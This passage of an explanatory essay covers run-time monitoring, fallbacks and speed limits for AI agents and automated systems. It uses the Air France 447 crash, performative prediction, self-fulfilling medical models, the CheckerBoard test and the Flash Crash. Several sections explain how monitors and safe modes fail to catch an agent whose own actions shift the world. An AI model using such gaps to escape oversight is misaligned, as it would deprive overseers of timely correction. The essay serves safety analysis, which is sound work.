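| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control |
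| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:40 | The captain, who had been resting, returns to the cockpit |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the ocean |

The procedure for unreliable airspeed is to hold a suitable pitch and engine thrust. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Within a minute of the disconnection it was stalling, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. It fell for more than three minutes, and all 228 people on board died.

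The probes were blocked only temporarily, and the displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most. The BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the right procedure, never recognised the stall and never tried to recover from it. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

The stall warning had a limited domain of validity too. It relied on measurements of the angle at which the air met the aircraft, and the computers treated these as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. The crew could easily have taken this to mean that pushing the nose down was a mistake.

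In terms of the Simplex design, the monitor worked but the fallback failed. The autopilot disconnected promptly, but this left a surprised crew flying in cloud at night, with confusing displays and less automatic protection against a stall. Proving that the monitor switches in time does little to establish safety unless someone has also shown that the fallback can cope with the situation at handover. For a human fallback, this requires evidence from realistic training and simulation, including how long people need to understand what has happened. The BEA recommended more training in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude.

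### The fallback in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wants to prove properties of the whole arrangement, including the switch. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which develops tools for the guaranteed safe AI approach, began in 2024 with the idea of a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within verified limits. In the current version of the programme's plan, Ammann describes a possible system for controlling physical processes that is essentially the Simplex design, with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller. The aim is to certify that together they meet requirements for safety, robustness and performance.

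In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its competition to choose a dedicated team to develop AI for the programme's tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so such a team seemed much less valuable. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for the team's work went to the tools instead.

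ARIA kept the goal of mathematical assurance. It also kept the toolkit for writing models and checking proofs, and extended it from physical control systems to software, hardware and other areas. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids from cyberattacks. The 2026 plan still lists the three-part control system as a possible application.

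A firewall is a sensible place to start, because its designers know the rules of the software far better than anyone knows how much grip a road has. But it will provide little evidence about the hardest part of a physical fallback, choosing a limit on how far the world can depart from the model. Ammann's plan does not specify how engineers should choose that limit or what assumptions the backup controller may depend on. A backup that was safe when engineers verified it may also become unsafe if the main controller has since changed the world around it.

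## What changes when the system's own actions alter the world?

When a system's own actions alter the world, residuals become a poor guide to whether anything is wrong, because a helpful action can make a sound prediction fail and a harmful one can make a false prediction come true. It also matters whether the system caused a shift, but watching the data is often not enough to tell.

### The Lucas critique

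Economists met this problem in models of whole economies. By the early 1970s the major models included a Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment which implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such a model can forecast well and still be wrong about the effects of a change in policy, because its parameters reflect people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect.

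In Lucas's own simple model, each firm sees the price of its product but can't tell at once whether demand for that product has risen or all prices have. It therefore produces more when prices rise faster than it expected. Output differs from its trend by

k × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose k is 0.5 and inflation has long varied around 2%, so firms expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who compares past years will find a stable relation between inflation and output, and may advise the government to aim for 4% permanently. But once firms expect 4%, output returns to trend while inflation stays at 4%.

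The model now overestimates output by one percentage point every year. Lucas notes that forecasters usually responded to a run of similar errors by adjusting the constant in the equation. Lowering it by one point here would make the forecasts right again. Yet the adjusted model still implies that 6% inflation would raise output by another 1%. Small forecast errors are evidence that a model works under the present policy, but not that it can predict the effects of a new one.

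Lucas calculated how much a tax credit for new equipment would increase investment, depending on how long firms expected the credit to last. In the most extreme comparison, a credit that came and went every other year had about seven times the effect of a credit of the same size that firms expected to last, because firms hurried to use the temporary credit before it lapsed.

Lucas thought economists had some hope of predicting the response to a policy if the government announced a clear rule and people understood it, but much less if the government changed course without explanation.

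### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a similar problem in machine learning. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative, and researchers often call the resulting shift in the data performative drift.

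D(m) is the distribution of data that results from deploying model m. A stable model has the lowest average error of any model on its own data, D(m), so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% if the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point added to the forecast.

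| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecasts are always 6.7 points too high, which makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. A monitor that tracks the average residual would eventually flag this model, but not the stable one. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error. If heads meant that a borrower defaulted, the optimal model would cause more defaults than the stable one.

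Retraining reaches the stable forecast quickly in this example, going from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error measure is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

A stable model can also be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model when each is judged on the data that results from deploying it. In some of these cases, ordinary retraining leads straight to that model. Stability is easier to check than optimality, which makes it tempting to settle for. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can confirm that a model is stable from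 that model's own data, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would have changed the world.

### When a residual is misleading

Suppose a model predicts that 50% of a group of patients will have complications after surgery. Doctors therefore give them a preventive treatment, and only 10% have complications. Among the first 20 patients, two have complications instead of the predicted ten. If the true rate were 50%, the chance of two or fewer would be about one in 5,000, so a monitor would report an error. But the model correctly predicted what would have happened without the treatment, and the system is working.

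Retraining could undo the benefit. Suppose the doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The retrained model predicts 10%, the doctors stop treating the group, and the complication rate returns to 50%. The next retraining starts the cycle again. No prediction is stable, because any prediction above 30% leads to a 10% rate and any other leads to a 50% rate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that sudden jumps like this are common when people act on a threshold, whereas most of the theory assumes the data change smoothly.

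A better model would include the action, predicting a 50% risk without treatment and 10% with it. Its residuals would be close to zero. But once every patient in the group receives the treatment, new data can test only the 10% prediction. If the risk without treatment later fell to 5%, the monitor might never detect it.

Suppose another model predicts that 80% of a group of patients will do badly even with treatment. Its developers trained it at a hospital that did not treat such patients. The new hospital does treat them, and only 30% do badly. The doctors there believe the model and withhold treatment as futile, and 80% do badly. The average residual is now zero, so the records collected after deployment seem to confirm the prediction. Checking the model against the new hospital's old records before deployment would have exposed the error.

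### Harm that looks like accuracy

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that this can happen even if the model was accurate to begin with. In their example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

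They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who survives than to a random one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With some invented survival rates and equal numbers of patients in each group, the result might look like this:

| | Before the model: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
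|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Overall survival falls from 60% to 45%, but the model appears to have improved, because the two groups have become easier to tell apart.

The formal result covers a simple setting with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the tumour grows fast. Before deployment, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither outcome is certain in either group.

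van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the treatment never makes the outcome less likely in either group, AUC can't fall after deployment. If the outcome is survival and the hospital used to treat everyone, the model does harm whenever the group that loses the treatment would have benefited from it. Both can be true at once, however well the model predicted past outcomes. In simulations with plausible treatment effects, AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse.

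A higher AUC can also be a good sign. If the hospital had previously treated no one, the same rise would mean the model had helped, because one group would have gained a useful treatment. Doctors who know the old policy can therefore interpret the change, at least in this simple setting. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated features and past policies to future work.

Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is more revealing in the radiotherapy example. The model had learned to predict 50% survival for fast-growing tumours, so the residual is large when survival falls to 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatments, or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. Any model that affects outcomes will therefore lose its calibration, whether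 it helps or harms patients.

This makes retraining a dangerous response to the alarm. The retrained radiotherapy model would correctly predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would keep withholding treatment from those patients. The model would then be calibrated and stable, and the alarm would stop. Detecting the harm requires tracking how patients fare and which treatments they receive, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

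### Testing for a self-caused shift

A monitor that detects a shift usually can't tell what caused it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples. An ageing population is an outside cause. A system that decides how urgently patients need care may change who comes to the hospital, which is a covariate shift. One that triggers preventive care changes what happens to similar patients, which is a concept shift. Because a system can cause either kind of shift, a monitor such as WATCH, which can distinguish some covariate shifts from concept shifts, still doesn't show whether the system was responsible. Outside causes and the system's own actions often both contribute, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models the data as a mixture of the two, in proportions that can change over time.

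*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test called CheckerBoard, which resembles the test signals that control engineers use to reveal hidden faults. Suppose a lender suspects that approving people at a certain income level attracts more applicants like them. CheckerBoard divides incomes into bands, approves everyone in some bands and rejects everyone in the others, then repeatedly swaps which bands are approved. If approvals attract similar applicants, the number of applicants in each band should rise while that band is approved, whereas changes caused by a recession would be unlikely to follow the same schedule.

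In the standard set-up, the program swaps its predictions after every 1,000 cases. Within each period, it compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and calculates how the shares of correct and incorrect predictions have changed. For each of the two classes, a statistical test at the 1% level checks whether these changes differ.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on simulated data drawn from many clusters of similar cases. Each cluster had a weight, initially between 0 and 1, that determined how often cases came from it. Whenever the program made a particular prediction about a case, the weight of that case's cluster changed by σ, the strength of the feedback. They ran each setting 50 times, with 100,000 cases per run. The table gives the share of runs in which the program detected a self-caused shift.

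| Feedback strength σ | Self-defeating feedback (similar cases become rarer) | Self-fulfilling feedback (similar cases become more common), in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

CheckerBoard is good at detecting strong feedback, but it reports feedback at the weakest level no more often than when there is none. Gower-Winter and colleagues report false detections in 0% to 20% of runs across all their experiments and consider this promising. The upper end of that range seems high, because two tests at the 1% level should give a false detection in at most about 2% of runs. One possible reason is that the statistical test assumes independent groups, but a rise in the share of correct predictions must lower the share of incorrect ones.

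The program usually worked despite outside changes, whether sudden or gradual. It did poorly when sudden changes came more often than the swaps, and it can also give a wrong result if a cluster happens to drift from one region to another between swaps. On a credit-card dataset in which only 0.172% of cases were fraud, it failed to detect the feedback at any strength.

When a simple classifier made the predictions, an ordinary detector that monitors the inputs found all but the weakest feedback, but it can't tell shifts caused by the classifier from other shifts. An ordinary detector that monitors the classifier's errors never found any feedback, because the feedback did not increase the errors and sometimes reduced them.

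CheckerBoard's main drawback is that its predictions are deliberately arbitrary. Each region receives each prediction half the time, so about half of the 100,000 predictions in a run are wrong. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but not for loans or medical care. Letting the ordinary model handle some cases reduces the harm but weakens the test. In one experiment, the detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when a simple classifier handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half. The classifier caused its own feedback and soon brought the data to a steady state, which left no shift to detect.

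*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more direct test for predictions that affect outcomes, by choosing predictions at random and comparing what happens. In the surgery example, suppose 40 patients are randomly labeled, with 20 labeled "high risk" and treated, and 20 labeled "low risk" and not treated. If there were two complications in the first group and ten in the second, the difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level. But the test would have caused about eight avoidable complications.

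### Can the cause be found without intervening?

In general it can't, because the same data may be consistent with both explanations. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove this for models that always give the same prediction for the same input. Suppose an outcome y depends on an input x and a prediction ŷ:

y = αx + βŷ.

Suppose the outcome is y = αx + βŷ, where ŷ is the model's prediction. If the model always predicts ŷ = x and the outcome is always y = x, the data show only that α + β = 1. The prediction may have no effect (β = 0), or it may be the sole cause of the outcome (β = 1). More data of the same kind will not distinguish between these possibilities.

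Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also identify exceptions. One is when the predictions contain randomness, for example because the developers add noise to protect privacy. Another is when the model is more complicated than the world. If the direct effect of x on y is linear but the model's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions. This works only if the researchers are right that the direct effect is linear.

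Treatment thresholds can also help show whether acting on a prediction changed the outcome. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, patients at 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but only those at 31% receive treatment. If the complication rate drops from 29% to 6% across the threshold, the treatment is probably the reason. This comparison requires no arbitrary predictions, but it reveals little about patients far from the threshold without further assumptions. All these methods need a record of the predictions, so developers who don't keep one may be unable to use them later.

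Recent surveys don't offer a general solution. Fybish and Susnjak list several ways to monitor shifts that a system causes itself, but each needs an intervention or strong causal assumptions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how data respond to a range of deployed models, and Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025), in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, know of no public dataset with known performative drift. CheckerBoard's detection rates therefore come from simulated feedback, and nobody knows which values of σ are realistic.

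The timing of a shift can help show whether the model caused it. Makowski and colleagues found in simulations that the drift changed whenever they retrained the model. Outside simulations, a shift that repeatedly changes direction just after updates would suggest that the model is the cause. A single change after an update is much weaker evidence, because a hospital may also change its staff or procedures when it introduces a new model.

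Randomising who uses the system is often better than randomising what it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which randomly chosen care-givers have access to the model and the others don't. Suppose the complication rate starts at 50% everywhere, and a year later it is 10% with the model and 45% without it. Outside causes then account for about five percentage points of the fall in the group with the model, and the model accounts for the other 35. Nobody receives a deliberately wrong prediction, but some patients have to wait for a system that may help them. Fybish and Susnjak warn that withholding a model's benefits also raises ethical concerns.

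Such a trial also needs a comparison group that the system doesn't affect. This is plausible for hospitals in different cities, but not for a navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down the same side road. Drivers without the app get stuck in the same traffic, so comparing the two groups would underestimate the app's effect.

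## Can detection keep pace with an agent that changes the world?

Detection can keep pace only if the alarm comes while someone can still prevent the harm. That depends on how fast the agent changes the world and on whether the monitor measures what is changing. A trial to find out whether the agent caused the change can come after the alarm.

### The time budget

An alarm is early enough if

(sampling interval × detection delay) + computation + response < time until the harm is irreversible.

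The detection delay here is measured in observations. Multiplying it by the sampling interval (the time between observations) converts it to time. The response includes everything from the alarm until the fallback takes effect.

*Towards Safe World Models* defines two latencies that together use up this budget. Detection latency runs from the start of the anomaly or hazard, as judged by something other than the monitor, to the first alert that the system can act on. Intervention latency runs from that alert until a fallback, a stop or a human takeover takes effect. The survey also recommends reporting the hazard deadline, because two detectors with similar accuracy scores are not equally useful if one raises its alarms after the last moment for a safe intervention.

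The wait between checks can delay detection more than the computation does. *Foresight* (2026) presents a failure detector for robots that handle objects, which runs once every 16 control steps. Each check takes about 183 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, nearly all of it spent running a learned world model. If the robot takes 20 control steps a second, the checks are 0.8 seconds apart, so a failure that starts just after one check can go unnoticed for almost a second, even if the next check reveals it. Simpler detectors that reuse the robot's own computations take less than a millisecond, but switching to one at the same checking interval would shorten this worst-case delay by less than a fifth.

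Other monitors run much less often. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a program checks the output of a deployed language-model agent every morning, so any faulty output it catches is at most 24 hours old. People had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier failures. The 24-hour limit is inferred from the schedule rather than measured, because the program raised no alarms in 12 days of live use. A daily check may be enough for an agent that drafts reports, but it is too slow for one that can transfer money.

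In satellite navigation for aircraft, a monitor must warn the crew within a fixed time, called the time to alert, if the error in the aircraft's position exceeds a set limit. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, list aerospace navigation among the applications that need a different approach from ordinary change-point detection. They count a change as completely missed if the alarm comes after the time to alert, so the aim is to maximise the probability of detection within that time instead of minimising the average delay.

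The two aims can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the crew needs a warning within six seconds and the monitor receives two measurements a second, or 12 in total. With an average run length of 10,000, CUSUM needs about 15 measurements on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so it would miss the deadline more often than not. It needs between four and five on average to detect a shift of two standard deviations, so it would almost always meet the deadline. The deadline therefore determines how small a shift the monitor can reliably detect.

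Sokolov and colleagues also show that a long average run length can be misleading. A monitor that raises no alarm for 10,000 observations and then always raises one has an average run length of just over 10,000, but it is certain to give a false alarm at a known moment. They prefer to limit the chance of a false alarm within any window of a given length, given that none has occurred before the window. If this chance is at most 0.1% in every window of 12 observations, the average run length is at least 11,989, but a long average run length does not guarantee any such limit.

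When an agent changes its own surroundings, doing more can leave less time to detect that its world model no longer applies. An aircraft does not have this problem with a satellite fault, because the aircraft's activity does not make the fault worse.

### A steady drift

A simple calculation illustrates the effect of the agent's speed. Suppose an agent's actions move the average of some monitored quantity by d standard deviations per step, with one observation per step. After i steps, the average is di standard deviations from its old value, and the next observation provides about (di)²/2 of evidence that something has changed. Adding this up over n steps gives roughly

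d²n³/6.

As in the ln(g)/K limit on detection speed, an alarm needs evidence of about ln(g), where g is the average run length. The number of steps to the alarm is therefore about

n = (6 ln(g)/d²)^(1/3),

and by then the average has moved by dn = (6d ln(g))^(1/3). For g = 10,000, the results are:

| Drift per step, in standard deviations | Steps until the alarm | Distance moved by then, in standard deviations |
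|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 381 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

When the world changes faster, the monitor raises the alarm sooner, but by then the world is further from the conditions where the model was validated. If the drift is ten times as fast, the alarm comes in less than a quarter of the steps, but the world has moved more than twice as far. This distance grows with the cube root of the speed, so to halve it, the agent would have to change the world at an eighth of the speed.

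These rough figures are probably optimistic for most real monitors, because they are for a monitor designed for exactly this drift. A monitor that has to learn the drift's rate and direction from the data takes longer. If it keeps adding new observations to its baseline, it may miss a slow drift altogether.

The table also doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses at each distance. A model may still be accurate four standard deviations from its old conditions, or it may fail at 0.4.

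### What the calculation leaves out

An agent can do some kinds of harm in a single step. If it deletes the only copy of a file, no drift builds up beforehand for a detector to catch, and the first residual comes after the loss. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the same point about robots that touch things, since observing the damage can't undo it. Only a check before the action can help in these cases.

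The calculation also assumes that the monitor measures the quantity that is drifting. An irrigation system might pump groundwater to keep a field's soil at a target moisture, using a world model that predicts how moist the soil will be after each watering. The pumping lowers the water table, which the system does not measure, and the residuals look normal for years until the well runs dry. In the formula for detection speed, K is zero for this change, so no amount of data would lead to an alarm.

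Suppose someone does install a gauge in the well, and the alarm comes in time. The system then falls back on a fixed watering schedule that engineers tested when the well was full. The schedule draws on the same well, and the system has already used up the water, so the fallback fails too, even though nobody has changed it.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, describes a smaller version of this problem. A robot is carrying a mug when its path becomes unsafe. It can set the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach. Before it continues, it has to check that the area is clear and the load is stable. According to the survey, a failure in shared sensors, models or timing can undermine both the decision to allow an action and the fallback meant to compensate if that decision is wrong.

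### The error rate depends on what the agent does

An agent can make its own model less reliable without changing the world, because ε, the chance that the model is wrong at a given step, depends partly on which situations the agent enters. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ on a safety guarantee treats ε as a property of the model alone.

Suppose a model is wrong at 0.01% of steps in familiar conditions and 1% in unfamiliar ones. During testing, the agent spends 1% of its steps in unfamiliar conditions, so ε is about 0.0002 and the bound over 1,000 steps is 82%. After deployment, unfamiliar conditions look rewarding to the agent, so it spends half of its steps there. Although neither the model nor the world has changed, ε is now about 0.005 and the bound is 0.6%.

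Planning can raise ε too. Suppose the model badly overestimates the value of one action in 1,000. An agent that picks actions at random will choose an overestimated one 0.1% of the time. A planner that compares 1,000 independent actions has a 63% chance that at least one of them is overestimated, and if the error is large, that action will look the best. An estimate of ε based on tests with a less thorough planner would therefore be much too low.

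Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that developers should assume distribution shift will occur. This makes it hard to justify any value of ε with past data alone, because those data were collected before the agent acted.

### The Flash Crash

In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped make US share prices fall too fast for people to stop. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, concluded that a mutual fund had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) as a hedge against losses. The pressure on prices led high-frequency trading programs to sell as well, and about 8,000 securities lost as much as 15% in minutes before rebounding. Not everyone in trading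 found this explanation convincing.

Whatever started the fall, automated orders set each other off in its last second. Terrence Duffy, then executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange where the contracts trade, described this to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). Many traders had placed stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level.

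| Central Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:45:27 pm | The contract trades just under 1,070 points, and several sellers push it down to 1,062 |
| Within the next second | A stop order for 150 contracts takes the price to 1,060.25, which triggers more stop orders and takes it to 1,059. That triggers another order for 150 contracts, which takes it to 1,056 |
| 1:45:28 pm | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
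| After the pause | Trading resumes at 1,056.75, and the price rises to 1,097 within three minutes |

The price fell by 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. A supervisor who needed two seconds to notice and react could not have interrupted the fall. More stop orders were about to trigger when the pause began.

The software was fast enough partly because it acted before a residual appeared. It paused trading when the next stop orders would have moved the price by more than a set amount, six points for this contract. The exchange could calculate this in advance because it held the orders. Few agents have such an exact model of what will happen next.

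The pause was also a good fallback. Nobody could trade during the five seconds, but people and programs could cancel their orders or enter new ones at a stated price, so buyers had time to return. Duffy credits the pause with stopping the fall. He was defending his company's safeguard, and we can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause, but the timing supports his claim.

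Other safeguards that day had gaps. The rules for halting the whole market did not apply because the Dow Jones index had fallen by slightly less than 10%, short of the 20% threshold for that time of day. Shares in the consulting company Accenture kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in them at 1:46:10, but orders went to other exchanges without a matching rule, and at 1:47:54 someone sold at one cent a share. A local alarm and fallback were of little use because trading could move elsewhere.

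CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a rule to stop trading in a stock on all US exchanges for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The rule can be applied without knowing why prices are moving, which is an advantage when the cause is in dispute.

### Can monitoring rescue a safety proof?

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI want run-time monitoring in case the world model behind a proof is wrong. If the monitor finds signs that it is, the system would switch to a safe mode in which people can turn it off.

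Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how this might work for a self-driving car. Monitors check whether the assumptions about the car's operating conditions still hold, and the car takes backup action if those assumptions are about to fail. The backup system has its own world model, with weaker assumptions, and its own, less demanding safety specification. For instance, the car might have to obey every traffic rule in normal conditions but only avoid collisions in other conditions. There could be several levels of backup.

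Sceptics doubt that the models will be good enough in the first place. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critics with written or recorded arguments. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world, or measurements of its present state, accurate enough to turn proofs into strong guarantees about what an AI will do there. He thinks rough estimates of failure rates would be a more reasonable goal.

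Biology is a hard case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that one group of proposals would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't know what much of human RNA does, and the proofs would also need quantum chemistry. He broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not think this can replace other work on AI safety.

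Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells. People's behaviour is too complicated to predict in detail, so they suggest a model that specifies a set of things a person might do, and a proof that covers all of them. This removes the need for accurate predictions, but if the set is wide enough to be trustworthy, the AI may have no action it can prove safe, just as a car could never move if it had to be safe even when its brakes failed completely.

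Monitoring partly answers the sceptics' objection, because noticing that a prediction has failed is much easier than building a model that never fails. A monitor for a chemical plant can detect that the temperature is 20 degrees too high without identifying the cause. But with monitoring, as with the monitors that ModelPlex derives, the proof establishes only that the system is safe for as long as the checks pass. After a check fails, the outcome depends on the time budget and the safe mode.

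The safe mode is the weakest part of the defence. Unlike most chatbots, a system that balances a power grid can't be turned off without harm. If the AI has been running the grid for years, the operators may no longer have the skills or equipment to do it themselves, so switching it off may become riskier the longer it is in charge. Proving that the safe mode is adequate also requires a world model, though possibly a much simpler one. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for systems whose effects spread widely through biology or society, and weakest for machines that can stop safely at any time.

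### Checking actions before taking them

Another defence is to keep the agent from leaving the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues would make this part of the safety specification, so the agent would have to check each action before taking it. These checks could also prevent single irreversible acts that a monitor would detect too late.

A model has to predict whether an action leads outside the domain, but its predictions may be wrong there. This was the problem with the simulated car whose model predicted that it would jump across a forbidden region.

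Engineers can avoid part of this circularity by defining the domain in terms of both situations and actions. The agent first checks whether anyone has tested the proposed action in the present situation, which requires no prediction. If so, the model is reliable for this step, and the agent can use it to check whether the next situation will also be inside the domain.

Suppose engineers have validated a model of a chemical reactor up to 80°C and found that its predictions are wrong by at most 3°C per step. The reactor is at 70°C. If the model predicts that an action will heat it by 8°C, the temperature could reach 81°C, so the agent must not take that action. It may take one with a predicted rise of 6°C, because the temperature will be at most 79°C. The next decision then starts inside the domain, so the same argument applies to every later step.

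This works only if the domain includes everything that matters. If a supplier delivers a less pure chemical and purity is not among the listed conditions, the 3°C limit may no longer hold, and the agent will pass its own check while making a mistake. The irrigation system would also pass, because each day's pumping is within the tested range and the harm comes from years of pumping. A check that covers only the next step can't detect an effect that builds up over thousands of steps, and predictions that far ahead are usually less reliable.

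The world can also leave the domain without the agent causing it. If the cooling fails, there may be no action that keeps the reactor below 80°C. Engineers therefore have to show that a permitted action always exists under the disturbances they expect, and they still need a monitor and a fallback for unexpected ones.

For physics, the requirement may be easy to meet but not very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems, so an agent is unlikely to leave the domain of known physics. It is much more likely to leave the domain of a model of a market, an ecosystem or a group of people, whose boundary nobody can specify precisely.

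### Limits on speed and scope

If the boundary is uncertain, engineers can limit how fast the agent approaches it. Suppose an agent moves a monitored quantity by v standard deviations per second, the monitor takes one observation a second, and the fallback takes ten seconds to become effective. The world keeps drifting during those ten seconds, so the total distance is about

(6v ln(g))^(1/3) + 10v.

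If engineers have shown that the fallback is safe up to two standard deviations from the validated conditions, the agent's speed limit with g = 10,000 is about 0.055 standard deviations per second. Halving the response time to five seconds would raise the limit to about 0.077. Taking ten independent observations a second instead of one would raise it to about 0.11, even with g increased tenfold to keep the hourly rate of false alarms from rising. A real limit would have to be lower, because many alarms come later than average.

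At higher speeds the second term is larger. An agent that moves the quantity by one standard deviation per second will move it about four standard deviations before the alarm and another ten before the fallback takes effect. Slowing such an agent reduces the total movement much more than it would if both terms followed the cube root, because the larger term shrinks in proportion to speed.

Some limits need hardly any model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that provably works only in a certain area or for a limited time, or that people can throttle or switch off remotely. They regard these as easier early projects because they don't require a complicated specification. Proving that a chip stops after 24 hours is much easier than proving that everything the AI does in those 24 hours is harmless.

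But these limits apply to the machine, not its effects. A chip that can't leave a building can still send instructions to people outside it, and a slow agent can still send a single message that causes a disaster. Limits on individual agents can also fail to limit the combined change they cause. In the Flash Crash, two of the stop orders that drove the price down were for only 150 contracts each, on a day when traders exchanged 5.7 million. A speed limit for a market or a shared network therefore has to apply to the combined change, as the SEC's rule does for each stock.

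A speed limit probably works best when it depends on how easily people can undo the action. An agent could make reversible changes without approval, in small batches, with enough time between batches for the monitor to detect a shift. For irreversible actions, it would need approval from a person or program that does not rely on the same world model. This would make the agent slower and less useful, and someone would still have to decide which actions are reversible. For example, lowering a water table by a centimetre is easy to reverse at first, but may not be after ten years.
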